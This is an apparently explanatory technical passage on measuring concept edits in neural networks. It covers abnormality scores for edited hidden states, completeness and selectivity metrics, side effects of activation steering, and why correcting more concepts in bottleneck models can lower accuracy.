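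Liu and Chen measured how often each score rated a wrong-mechanism success as more abnormal than a genuine one, so chance is 50%. On the pronoun task, the distance to the nearest real state and the distance to a flat patch fitted to nearby real states scored 21–46%. Neither exceeded 62% on any task. A score below 50% means that the edits that used a planted pathway were usually closer to real states than the genuine successes were. One plausible reason is that a small edit can change the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Mahalanobis distance scored from 28% to 82%, depending on the model, task and type of pathway.

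Distance scores also raise false alarms. In a small artificial network, Liu and Chen set each score's cutoff to catch 90% of the pernicious edits. At those cutoffs, the three distance scores flagged 93–100% of harmless shifts in the null space. Grant and colleagues' test isolates the abnormal part of an edit, adds it to other real states and checks whether the output changes. It flagged only 4% of the harmless shifts. In the language models, however, its scores ranged from 23% to 87%.

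Liu and Chen had more success with a test of the later layers. They ran each edited state through the network again while keeping every later feedforward unit within its usual range for prompts with the same answer. The more the model's preference for that answer shrank, the more the edit had relied on abnormal activity. The test scored 82–100% when the planted pathways pushed individual units out of range, the kind of abnormality it is designed to detect. When only the combination of units was abnormal, its score fell to 39–70% in the three larger models. A version that also checked combinations raised most of those scores to 73–85%, but it was no better than chance for pronouns in one model.

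In the same four models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard edits depended strongly on units outside their usual range. This suggests that standard edits rarely rely on one kind of hidden pathway, but the test caught at most 2.6% of planted cases in which each unit was within its usual range and only the combination was abnormal. Searching for an edit that produces a chosen answer, as distributed alignment search does, is riskier. When Liu and Chen ran this method on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task depended mainly on those pathways.

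Laguna's search has less opportunity to exploit such shortcuts because it optimises the probe's readings without using the classifier's answer. A doctor may also care less than a researcher about how a correction works, as long as the new prediction is right. Corrections with large values of λ improved predictions in tests on data like the training data, but a hidden dependence on context might appear only with images from another hospital. A large distance is a reason to test the edit's effects on later layers and in new contexts, though these tests are worth running even when the distance is small.

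## How is damage to other concepts and outputs measured?

An edited hidden state can look normal and still misrepresent its input, so researchers measure collateral change by comparing each concept before and after the edit on the same input. They either read the other concepts from the edited state with additional probes or run the rest of the network and examine its output.

### Completeness and selectivity

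The probe that guided an edit is a poor measure of the result. Laguna's search adjusts the state to bring that probe's reading close to the target value, so the reading will look right even if the search exploited a flaw in the probe. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) instead evaluates edits with separate validation probes.

These probes are trained on examples that were not used to train the editing probe. Canby and colleagues also discard some of those examples until the target concept and the other concept are statistically independent. Otherwise, a validation probe for support devices might rely partly on signs of edema. Edits to edema would then change its output even if the state still held the same information about support devices.

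Completeness measures how close the target concept comes to its new value:

completeness = 1 − TV(reading after the edit, wanted reading)

TV is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no concept, it is the difference between the two probabilities of "yes". If a doctor sets edema to "present" and the validation probe then gives it a probability of 0.95, the completeness is 0.95. If an edit is meant to delete a concept instead of changing its value, the probe should give every value the same probability, and Canby and colleagues rescale the distance so that the score still runs from 0 to 1.

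Selectivity measures how little another concept moves:

selectivity = 1 − TV(reading after the edit, reading before the edit) ÷ m

The number m is the largest distance the reading could have moved from its starting point. If the probability of support devices falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has moved 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so the selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75. When there are several other concepts, the selectivity is the average of their scores. The formula assumes that the edit should change only the target concept.

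Reliability is the harmonic mean of the two scores:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity ÷ (completeness + selectivity)

This gives 0.84 for the example. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity and almost no completeness, so its reliability is close to 0, whereas an ordinary average would give it about 0.5.

Canby and colleagues tested only two concepts, which are fairly easy to make independent. The 13 findings in the X-ray example have 8,192 possible combinations, and most of them will be rare or absent in any collection of images, so a researcher would probably have to balance edema against one other finding at a time.

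### Changing the number of a subject

Canby and colleagues applied these scores to six kinds of edit in BERT, an early language model that predicts missing words. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", the verb should be singular to match "boy", even though the plural "keys" is next to the gap. Each edit was meant to change or delete the subject's number (singular or plural) in the hidden state, and selectivity measured how much the reading for the neighbouring noun's number changed. The researchers trained the editing probes on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers were correlated, because such correlations can't always be removed.

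Three of the edits show the range of results. INLP is a form of the concept removal described earlier, and deletes one probe's direction after another. AlterRep uses the same probes, but then pushes the state to the side of each probe's boundary that represents the new value. FGSM uses a small neural network as its probe and moves every coordinate of the state by the same amount, up or down, whichever brings the probe's output closer to the new value. The scores below are for BERT's final layer, with each method set to the strength at which it is most reliable.

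| Edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

INLP had the highest selectivity of the three methods, but it also changed the target least. Stronger edits were generally more complete and less selective, so selectivity is hard to interpret without the completeness achieved at the same strength.

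The ranking also depended on the layer. FGSM and two similar methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, while AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT encodes number less linearly in its earlier layers. By the final layer, a linear output layer has to be able to use it, so a linear edit is enough and a more flexible one mostly adds damage. Across all layers, FGSM and one of those similar methods achieved the best balance of completeness and selectivity, in layer 4.

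A large effect on the answer was a poor guide to the quality of an edit. BERT chose the right verb form 98.6% of the time without editing, and AlterRep reversed nearly all of these choices at most strengths. FGSM could reverse about as many, but only at strengths above its most reliable one, where it changed the neighbouring noun's number far more. Tuning FGSM for the biggest change in the output would have meant selecting one of these more damaging settings.

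### Can the validation probes be trusted?

A validation probe is trained only on unedited states. If an edit moves the state off-manifold, the probe has to extrapolate, and its reading may be wrong. Its reading for support devices, for example, could stay steady despite real damage to that concept, or might change only because the state is unlike those in the training data.

Canby and colleagues use this problem to explain why INLP and the other deletion method scored so low on completeness. No English sentence has a subject that is neither singular nor plural, so no real state shows what a probe should output after a deletion. They argue that replacing one value with another is safer, because changing "boy" to "boys" gives a real sentence that matches the edit. But the edited state may still not resemble the state that the real sentence produces. The validation probe may also share a flaw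 with the editing probe, since both were trained on the same kind of data.

Selectivity and completeness scores also depend on the type of validation probe. Most of the reported results use small neural networks as probes. When Canby and colleagues switched to linear probes, the methods kept the same order of reliability in each layer, but the linear edits appeared less selective and the deletions more complete. A linear probe can fail to detect a concept that a neural network can still recover. A selectivity of 0.72 therefore depends on the probe used to measure it, and it is worth checking how far the edited state is from real ones before relying on that score.

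### Moving Paris to Asia

Testing the output avoids this difficulty because it directly measures how the rest of the network responds to the edited state. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) does this for entities with several known attributes. A city, for example, has a country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose we want to change only the continent of Paris. We run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the hidden state at "Tokyo". We then run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and replace the part of the state at "Paris" that we think encodes the continent with the same part of Tokyo's state. If the edit works, the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia". Finally, we make the same edit while the model processes "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be "French", not "Japanese".

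The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute for which the answer changes to the second city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute for which the answer keeps the first city's value, averaged over the other attributes. Suppose a continent edit succeeds on 80% of prompts and preserves the country on 50%, the time zone on 40%, the language on 80%, and latitude and longitude on 90% each. The cause score is 80%, the isolation score is 70%, and the overall score is their average, 75%. Huang and colleagues generally use only prompts that the unedited model answers correctly, so they don't count its existing mistakes as damage.

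Several methods were tested on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Some test prompts involved new cities or other new items, and others asked about familiar ones in new wording. Distributed alignment search, which learns which part of the state to copy, scored 57% on both. Training it to also leave the other attributes unchanged raised its score to 60% on new items and 66% on new wording. Replacing the entire state scored about 40%.

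These scores look less impressive given that an edit that does nothing would score about 50% overall, since it would preserve every other attribute but almost never change the target. Copying features from a sparse autoencoder scored 49% and 47%, slightly worse than leaving the model alone. A harmonic mean would have given the edit that does nothing a score near 0, so the cause and isolation scores are more informative separately than as an average.

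Huang and colleagues could not separate some attributes with any supervised method they tried. Country and language changed together, as did latitude and longitude, while language and continent could be separated. *SAEBench* (2025), which adapts the test for sparse autoencoders, gives the example of a successful edit that puts Paris in Japan but keeps its language French. That standard suits an experiment on where a model stores each fact, but someone who wants a coherent account of a Japanese Paris would want the language to change too.

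### A map of side effects

RAVEL measures short factual answers, so it can't show whether an edit makes a model more cautious or more long-winded. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues looked for such changes in longer responses from three language models, across 67 behaviours ranging from giving examples to refusing harmful requests. They computed a mean-difference vector for each behaviour and kept the 47 to 52 per model that reliably changed the intended behaviour.

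They steered with each vector at five strengths on 96 prompts, which covered coding, emotional support, borderline harmful requests and three other contexts. Another language model then rated every response on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each prompt, Ong and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ratings of behaviour B as the strength of steering towards A increased. The size of the side effect is

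effect of A on B = average slope over the prompts × width of the range of strengths

At an ordinary 5% threshold, about 170 of the 3,432 pairs for one model would appear significant by chance, so Ong and colleagues corrected for multiple tests. After the correction, 33% to 50% of the pairs still showed an effect, depending on the model. Steering one behaviour changed roughly 22 to 33 others. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were much larger. In the smallest model, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised the rating for initiative by 1.09 points.

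These changes occurred in readable text. Ong and colleagues limited the steering strengths so that the unsteered model assigned the responses only slightly lower probability than usual, and they excluded highly repetitive text. A fluency check alone would therefore have missed the side effects.

One pattern accounts for about 64% of the map's variation in each model. Many vectors make responses either more elaborate, with more examples and explanation, or more terse. Length explains at most 19% of the measured effects, so the judge isn't just reacting to length. About half of the significant effects remain largely unchanged when the main pattern is removed, and in two of the models these include many of the effects on safety.

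The effects of steering two behaviours on each other aren't symmetric. In 18–26% of pairs where both effects are significant, they have opposite signs. For example, steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The similarity between two steering vectors is the same in either order, so it can't predict both effects correctly in these cases. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in effects. Similarity to the refusal direction, a common safety check, also didn't predict how much refusals changed.

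Ong and colleagues therefore predict the effect of A on B by following the vector through the network:

predicted effect of A on B = (W × v) · r

Here v is the steering vector for A, and W is a matrix that predicts how a shift at the steered layer will appear four or five layers later. The vector r comes from a linear probe for B at that later layer. Swapping A and B changes both v and r, so the predicted effect of steering A on B can have the opposite sign from the predicted effect of steering B on A. Fitting W and the probes took about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered responses per model, while measuring the full map took about 128,000 steered responses.

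Among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast got the sign right in 68–78% of cases, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Plain vector similarity got 66–75% of the signs right among its own largest predictions, and the difference between it and the forecast wasn't statistically clear in any single model. The pairs that the forecast flagged included only 18–23% of the largest measured effects. The forecast can help identify which behaviours to test first, but an edit that raises no warning isn't necessarily safe.

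Ong and colleagues' data also support the objection to validation probes. In the smallest model, they measured how steering moved the hidden states, then used probes trained on ordinary text to predict the side effects. The predictions had a rank correlation of only 0.33 with the measured effects. When they refitted the probes to the effects of steering, the correlation rose to 0.65 on vectors left out of the fitting. The edited states therefore contained much more information about the side effects than the ordinary probes detected. Some of those probes may have been weak on unedited text too, so unusual states may not explain the whole gap.

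A second language model from a different developer gave ratings that closely matched the first model's, with a rank correlation of 0.93. But when a human rater scored 15 of the most important behaviours, agreement met the researchers' standard for only four.

### General performance

An edit can also reduce a model's ability to write, follow instructions or solve problems. A common measure is perplexity, which shows how surprising a text is to a language model:

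perplexity = exp(−average log probability of each token, given the tokens before it)

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 10 equally likely tokens. Researchers measure either the steered model's perplexity on ordinary text, where a rise means worse predictions, or the unsteered model's perplexity on the steered model's output, where a high value indicates strange text. The second test can make a successful edit look harmful, because a recipe that keeps mentioning bridges is surprising even when it is well written. It can also miss a model that repeats one phrase endlessly, because repetition is easy to predict. Ong and colleagues therefore combined a 20% limit on the rise in perplexity with a check for repetition.

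Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, use a language model as a judge instead. They steer towards 500 concepts while the model answers ordinary instructions, and the judge gives each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for expressing the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three. Scores of 2, 1 and 2 give 1.5 overall, but an answer that gets 0 for relevance or fluency gets 0 overall, however strongly it expresses the concept. They choose the steering strength for each concept on half of the instructions and report the score on the other half.

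*Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) later used the same test and introduced A-PSR, a method that steers at every layer. A-PSR learns to imitate the changes that a prompt makes to the hidden states, including how much each token's state should change. The scores below are for two sizes of Gemma 2, and the single-layer methods steer at layer 20.

| Method | 2 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
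|---|---|---|
| A-PSR | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| ReFT-r1 (trained steering vector) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Mean difference | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Linear probe's direction | 0.091 | 0.108 |

The low score for probe directions fits the earlier distinction between reading and writing a concept. Wu and colleagues found that a linear probe detected the concepts about as well as the mean difference did but was much worse at steering. They also found that stronger steering made the answers less relevant with every method.

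The overall score can conceal this loss. Heyman and Vandeputte attribute A-PSR's advantage over prompting to stronger expression of the concept, while relevance fell noticeably in the smaller model. Individual scores may also be unreliable. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) found answers that matched the requested topic but still received a concept score of 0. It also improved the results for sparse autoencoders by using labelled data to choose features, though prompting still did better. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) objects that many of the concepts are very narrow, and that the prompts are sampled from ordinary instructions rather than designed to test particular concepts.

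A fair comparison of methods has to account for edit strength. Equal vector lengths aren't enough, because networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others. One solution is to adjust the strength of each method until the answers are equally coherent, then compare how strongly they express the target concept. Heyman and Vandeputte did this for three personality traits, scoring both coherence and trait expression from 0 to 100.

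Which method scores higher can depend on how coherent the answers must be, so a comparison at only one level of coherence can be misleading. In Qwen2.5-7B, the mean difference scored 74.8 for the traits at a coherence of 80, while a trained vector scored 69.5. When Heyman and Vandeputte required the answers to be as coherent as those from prompting, the trained vector scored 51.8 and the mean difference scored 34.8.

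Another option is to set a minimum quality and discard whatever falls below it. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) does this for 50 of Wu and colleagues' concepts. Requiring scores of at least 1.0 for fluency and relevance reduced each method's advantage over the unsteered model by at most a tenth. The loss rose sharply above 1.2, especially for the strongest methods, and by 1.7 no concept met the minimum for every method. A strict minimum makes methods hard to compare because each is scored on different concepts.

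Yang and colleagues plot the strength of the concept against the damage over a range of edit strengths, so they don't have to choose a single point. They evaluate 23 methods and add tests of exam questions, mathematics, language understanding, refusals of harmful requests, social bias and truthfulness. They calculate the loss in score on each test as a share of its scoring range, then average these shares.

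Every activation-steering method in their comparison that expressed concepts more strongly than prompting also caused more damage on average. A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.20 points in the smaller Gemma 2 model and 1.30 in the larger one, with average losses of 0.11 and 0.12. This doesn't contradict Heyman and Vandeputte's result, because their overall score measured damage only through relevance and fluency. Prompting still gives the operator no simple way to adjust the strength, and methods such as A-PSR can produce a stronger effect if the loss is acceptable.

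The average loss can also be small despite a serious problem on one test, if the other tests change little. Yang and colleagues found that the ranking of methods varied between tests. An operator who uses steering for medical questions should therefore look at truthfulness and knowledge separately.

### Controls for a sound test

Repeating the edit with a random vector of the same length shows how much damage comes from disturbing the hidden state at all. Yang and colleagues make this vector by shuffling the labels of the training examples before computing the mean difference, so it still reflects how real states vary. In a small check by Ong and colleagues, random vectors changed the ratings by about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength.

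Comparing a concept vector with random directions doesn't show whether a side effect is specific to that concept. In Ong and colleagues' results, the behaviour being measured explained 34–49% of the variation in the size of side effects, while the behaviour being steered explained only 5–15%. For example, many different vectors may change initiative. Comparing a politeness vector with vectors for several unrelated concepts would show whether its effect on initiative is unusual.

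Testing an edit at several strengths helps because damage doesn't always grow steadily with strength. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved a model's performance on unrelated tests. Someone who tested only a weak edit might therefore conclude that the vector is beneficial. Reversing the vector removed or reversed these gains, so they probably came from the vector's content and not from a harmless disturbance. It is also best to choose the final strength on different examples from those used to report the damage, as Wu and colleagues do.

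The test prompts must be able to reveal each side effect. A vector that weakens refusals will look harmless if all the prompts ask for recipes. It is especially useful to test in contexts that weren't used to build or tune the edit. Yang and colleagues built vectors from English examples and tested them in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. In the smaller Gemma 2 model, the mean-difference vector raised the concept score by 0.31 points both in English and in the other languages. Most of the damage showed up only in the scores for relevance and fluency. Relevance fell by 0.27 points in English and 0.61 in the other languages, and fluency fell by 0.26 in English and 0.58 in the others.

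For an image classifier, another check is to set a concept to the value the probe already confidently predicts. The edit should be tiny, and the classifier's accuracy should hardly change.

Before running these tests, researchers should list the concepts that are allowed to change, with the direction and rough size of each expected change. They should also list properties that must stay the same, such as the patient's age and the make of the scanner. The list can't cover concepts that nobody thought to name. This is one reason to add a score such as Nguyen and colleagues', which averages the shifts along many directions.

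We can adapt Canby and colleagues' selectivity formula to use such a list with a small change. For a concept that should change, we compare its final reading with the expected one instead of the original. Suppose a doctor corrects edema, which should raise the probability of lung opacity from 0.3 to 0.9. If the edit leaves it at 0.3, the original formula gives a perfect selectivity of 1. The adapted formula gives only 0.33, because the reading is off by 0.6 out of a possible 0.9.

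## Why can correcting more concepts lower accuracy?

A doctor who corrects one missed finding may correct several more. To see whether this helps, researchers plot an intervention curve, which shows the model's accuracy as more concepts are set to their true values. Some published curves dip before they recover, and others fall from start to finish, even though each correction adds true information.

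Correcting more concepts would not lower average accuracy in a model that calculated the exact probability of each answer from all the information it was given, though it could make a single prediction worse. A concept bottleneck model instead puts the corrected values into a fixed formula learned in training. If the formula matches the real rule, correcting every concept removes all the error. *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) describes a model that learned the rule for a pendulum task almost exactly, as 8 × sin(θ) + 10, and its error fell to zero as the share of corrected concepts approached 100%. But while some concepts are still wrong, correcting others may not reduce the error, even with a perfect formula.

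A summary score can look good even when accuracy drops partway through the corrections. Laguna and colleagues define "intervenability" as the model's loss before the corrections minus its loss afterwards, averaged over inputs and over sets of corrections. This average can be positive even if many of the corrections increase the loss. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) uses the average change in accuracy per added group of concepts as one of its scores. The intermediate accuracies cancel out, so this score is the final accuracy minus the initial accuracy, divided by the number of groups. A curve that collapses halfway and recovers gets the same score as one that rises steadily between the same endpoints.

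### Errors that cancel

Suppose a model answers "yes" when two concept values add up to at least 0.8. The true values are (1, 0), so the right answer is "yes". The model predicts the concept values as (0.4, 0.6).

| Concepts corrected | Values used | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.4, 0.6) | 1.0 | Yes |
| Second only | (0.4, 0) | 0.4 | No |
| First only | (1, 0.6) | 1.6 | Yes |
| Both | (1, 0) | 1.0 | Yes |

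The first prediction is 0.6 too low and the second is 0.6 too high, so the errors cancel. Correcting only the second concept halves the total concept error, but nothing offsets the first error anymore, so the answer becomes wrong.

An average curve dips only if such cases are common. Suppose the model's output is the sum of two concept values whose errors have mean 0, equal variance s² and correlation ρ. The average squared error of the sum is 2s²(1 + ρ) before any correction and s² after one. A single correction makes the output worse on average only if ρ is below −0.5. If the errors are independent, the correction halves the average squared error. Training both halves of a model together might encourage errors that cancel, since they don't harm the answer, but this is a conjecture.

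The order of correction also affects how quickly the error falls. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, compared several orders on the bird photographs. Halving the error took 43 of the 112 corrections in random order, but only 12 when they started with the concepts whose predicted probabilities were closest to 0.5. Another rule picks the concept whose correction is expected to change the answer most. It worked best on photographs of skin disease, but it requires running the second half of the model 2k + 2 times for k concepts. No order was best everywhere, and a rule designed to reduce uncertainty about the answer did worse than random choice on some models.

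None of these rules can reliably avoid the problem of cancelling errors. In the example above, both predictions are 0.1 away from 0.5, so they are equally uncertain. If we treat them as probabilities, correcting the first concept has a 60% chance of changing the answer and correcting the second has a 40% chance. A rule that picks the concept most likely to change the answer corrects the first, and the answer stays right. But if the true values were (0, 1), which is more likely given the predictions, the same choice would give 0 + 0.6 and a wrong "no".

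### Rises, dips and falls in one benchmark

*Measuring What Matters* tests bottleneck models on pictures of invented robots. The models have to tell two types of robot apart, and the concepts are body parts, such as the shape of the head. Because the researchers wrote the rule that connects the parts to the type, they know which concepts matter. Four of their results show how much intervention curves can differ:

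| Model and source of corrections | No corrections | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard bottleneck, true values | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| Standard bottleneck, expert who is right 80% of the time | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| Energy-based bottleneck, true values | 87.3% | 85.0% | 85.4% | 91.0% |
| Bottleneck with machine-labelled concepts, true values | 71.9% | 60.8% | 57.3% | 53.6% |

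The first three rows use the seven concepts in the researchers' rule. In the last row, the model learned from concept labels produced by CLIP, a network that matches images with text.

The second curve rises and then falls because some of the corrections are wrong. The first correction goes to the concept most likely to change the answer, where an expert who is right 80% of the time can help a lot. Later corrections probably go to concepts that the model had already predicted correctly, and the expert gets one in five of them wrong.

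A corrector's average accuracy isn't enough to predict how useful it will be. A language model and the simulated expert both answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly, but the language model achieved only 11% of the gain from perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the expert. The language model was guessing whether the robots had knees, the concept that needed correction most often. When the researchers swapped the two correctors' answers on knees alone, their results swapped too.

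### Inputs the predictor never saw in training

The second half of a bottleneck model is trained on either true concept values or predicted ones, but a partly corrected list mixes the two. Suppose a model predicts 0.9 for "black wings" and 0.1 for "red wings", and the bird's wings are red. If only "red wings" is corrected, the list describes a bird whose wings are both black and red. Koh and colleagues correct all the wing colours together, which avoids this combination but not every unfamiliar mixture.

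The knee X-ray model was trained in three ways. Its first half predicts concepts from the X-ray, and its second half predicts severity from those concepts. In the independent model, the second half learns from true concept values. In the sequential model, it learns from the first half's predictions, and in the joint model, both halves train together. Before any corrections, the independent model had the largest error, 0.435 against 0.418 on a severity scale from 0 to 3. After all ten concepts were corrected, it had the smallest. This fits the idea that a predictor works best on the kind of values it was trained on. Correcting two concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

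Corrections didn't help every joint model. When Koh and colleagues gave concept accuracy very little weight in training, replacing the predicted concepts with their true values slightly increased the error on knee X-rays. On the bird photographs, corrections helped the independent and sequential models but not the joint one, even though its concept predictions were accurate. That model received raw scores, so a correction had to set a score to its 5th or 95th percentile instead of to 0 or 1. A joint model that received probabilities did benefit from corrections, but its error before them was 22.4%, compared with 19.9% for the model that received raw scores.

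The format of the corrected value therefore affects the result. This comparison doesn't show exactly why, because retraining the model on probabilities may also have changed what information its concept entries carried. The training method doesn't always matter, since Laguna and colleagues found similar intervention curves for all three methods on synthetic data and chest X-rays. Koh and colleagues found that corrections were less effective when the second half of the knee model was linear instead of a small neural network, but could not explain why.

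The evidence is more direct for the energy-based model in the table, which predicts the type of robot from the image until someone corrects a concept, then switches to predicting it from the concept values. To measure how much the switch alone lowers accuracy, *Measuring What Matters* "corrected" concepts to the model's own yes-or-no predictions, so no concept changed its value. On the robots that received corrections, accuracy fell by an average of 11.2 percentage points. With corrections to the true values, it fell by 1.6 points, so the new information made up for most of the loss.

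### Leakage that a correction erases

A concept's predicted value may contain information about the answer that isn't part of the concept. This is called leakage, and it can make a true correction lower accuracy. Suppose an X-ray model outputs 0.9 for edema when the heart is enlarged and 0.7 when it isn't. Both values mean "edema present", but the second half of the model can learn to treat the higher value as a sign of heart disease. If a doctor confirms the edema and the model replaces 0.7 with 1, the change removes that extra information and may even wrongly suggest heart disease.

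Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) explain in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that ordinary training requires each entry to predict its concept but doesn't prevent the entry from encoding anything else. In the worst case, one entry could encode the whole image. To prevent this, they add a penalty for any information in an entry that can't be predicted from the concept's value alone. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the entry towards 3 or −3, which also gives the user a definite value to insert.

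The best evidence that leakage can spoil corrections comes from the robot benchmark. Supplying the standard model's own yes-or-no predictions made no difference to its accuracy, while the true values raised it by 25.4 points on the robots that received corrections. Models with automatically chosen or labelled concepts behaved quite differently:

| Concepts | Change with the model's own answers | Change with true values |
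|---|---|---|
| Labelled by CLIP | −11.3 points | −14.7 points |
| Written by a language model | −7.8 points | −7.8 points |
| Single words ranked by CLIP | −5.2 points | −5.2 points |

Replacing the original scores with the model's own answers lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with the true values, so most of the damage came from overwriting the scores. *Measuring What Matters* attributes this damage to the loss of leaked information. But the test moved each score to its 5th or 95th percentile, which also gave the predictor more extreme inputs than usual, so the test can't fully separate the effect of lost information from that of unfamiliar values.

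Correcting more concepts can also lower accuracy on real images. On photographs of skin lesions, the accuracy of a model with automatically labelled concepts fell from 69.7% to 60.0% after up to two corrections, then recovered to 68.8% when all concepts were corrected. For a model trained on clinicians' labels, correcting every concept raised accuracy from 69.0% to 83.8%. In a single training run on photographs of 25 bird species, the accuracy of a similar model with automatically labelled concepts barely changed with up to ten corrections, but correcting every concept cut it from 84.8% to 44.5%.

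Galliamov and colleagues tried to remove the dips by reducing leakage. They added a training penalty on the information that the concepts carry about the image, while still rewarding accurate concepts and answers. Joint models that pass on graded concept values had pronounced dips in the middle of their curves without the penalty, but their curves rose steadily with it. On the bird photographs, average accuracy over the whole curve rose from 54.4% to about 65%, although accuracy before any corrections improved by only about two points. One measure of leakage fell from 4.69 to about 2.0.

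This supports leakage as a cause of the dips, but the penalty may also have changed other properties of the models. The leakage scores don't explain the shapes of all the curves. Joint models that pass on only yes-or-no values scored 4.31, which differs from 4.69 by less than the measurement's uncertainty. Yet Galliamov and colleagues describe the pronounced dips only for the models with graded values.

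Deliberately wrong corrections can help show whether a model uses its concepts at all. In the 2026 version of *Concept Labels Are Not Enough*, Huang, Lai and Yue found that one type of model gained less from correct values than the others and also lost less from wrong ones. We would expect this if part of the answer bypassed the concept values, but they ran each model only once and don't claim to have measured leakage. Leaked information can also spoil corrections on inputs unlike the training data, which is called leakage poisoning.

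### Concepts missing from the list

A model can't use a fact that its concepts don't express. This usually limits the accuracy that corrections can reach, but doesn't by itself make accuracy fall as more concepts are corrected. In one version of the robot test, the model had concepts for six foot shapes, but 40% of the test robots had other kinds of feet. All six concepts were false for those robots, so correcting them couldn't show whether the feet were pointed or flat. With all concepts corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy still rose from 77.6% to 85.7%.

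Shin and colleagues found a similar limit in synthetic data. When they hid half of the concepts and corrected all the rest, about 13% of the answers were still wrong. With no hidden concepts, the error fell to zero.

Missing concepts do more harm when they encourage leakage. If heart size affects the answer but isn't on the concept list, a model can improve its predictions by encoding heart size in its edema score. Correcting the edema score then erases that information. This may explain why corrections on the skin disease photographs increased the error of Shin and colleagues' sequential and joint models. They suggested leakage and a limited list of concepts as possible causes but tested neither.

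Laguna and colleagues saw the same pattern when they generated answers that depended on 90 unlisted concepts as well as the listed ones. They used a probe to predict the listed concepts from a trained network's hidden state, then trained a new predictor that saw only the probe's outputs. Correcting concepts made this "post hoc" bottleneck worse. They too propose leakage as a possible reason. Adding a direct linear path from the hidden state to the answer didn't help.

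On the same data, editing the original network's hidden state improved its predictions. This may be because the edit leaves most of the hidden state in place, including what it encodes about the missing concepts, whereas a bottleneck correction replaces the whole entry. Editing a hidden layer may therefore be safer for a doctor with an incomplete list of findings, provided the edit affects the later layers.

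### True for the species, wrong for the photograph

Some corrections do harm because the labels used to make them are wrong. Shin and colleagues selected bird photographs for which the model had already predicted every concept correctly, so corrections should have changed nothing. They then followed a common practice of setting a concept to 0 when the relevant body part isn't visible. If a black tern's wings are hidden, for example, this rule changes "black wings" from present to absent, although the species has black wings. The error kept rising as they "corrected" more concepts, and ended at more than seven times its original level. There is little doubt that the rule caused this, since the concept values were right until it changed them.

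The opposite problem arises with photographs of unusual birds. Most black terns in the collection have black underparts, but some have white ones. Majority voting labels the underparts of all black terns as black, and the model learns to identify the species from that label. If a user correctly enters "white underparts" for one of the pale birds, the model may choose the wrong species, whereas the incorrect entry "black" would give the right one. Shin and colleagues point out that this could be unfair if the concepts described people, because a model might classify members of a minority correctly only when it got their characteristics wrong.

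Experiments that use the majority labels as the true values will not reveal this failure, because they simulate a user who always enters what is typical of the species, even when the photograph shows something else. Chest X-ray labels have a related weakness, because radiologists leave some findings out of their reports. If an experimenter counts those findings as absent, a supposed correction could replace a right prediction with a wrong value.

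### Several corrections in one hidden state

Corrections to a hidden layer may also add up to a large shift, even if each one moves the state only a moderate distance. Suppose each shift has a Mahalanobis length of 2. If the shifts are perpendicular on that measure, four corrections move the state by 4 and thirteen move it by 7.2. If every pair of shifts has a cosine of 0.3, thirteen corrections move it by about 15.5. The later layers might handle the first few edits well and then fail as the state moves further from normal, so accuracy would rise and then fall.

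This explanation is only a proposal. A patient who really has several findings may also have a hidden state far from the original one, so a large shift isn't necessarily a mistake. Laguna and colleagues also saw an improvement even at the largest λ, which is weak evidence against the explanation.

Very few researchers have published intervention curves for networks edited through a probe. The main set comes from Laguna and colleagues, who don't describe any curves that clearly rise and then fall. Corrections improved the untuned networks on synthetic data and on several datasets of ordinary photographs, but not on two large datasets of chest X-rays.

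The X-ray result is surprising because the task is to decide whether there is any finding, and confirming even one of the listed diseases should nearly settle it. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the original network may not rely much on these concepts. The probes were also far less accurate here, ranking a patient with a given finding above one without it about 74% of the time, compared with 99% for attributes in the animal photographs. Yet fine-tuning only the later layers to respond to such edits made corrections effective, so the edited states did contain usable information. A correction can therefore change a probe's output without affecting what the original later layers predict. Post hoc bottlenecks were no safer on these images, where corrections helped slightly, had no effect or did harm.

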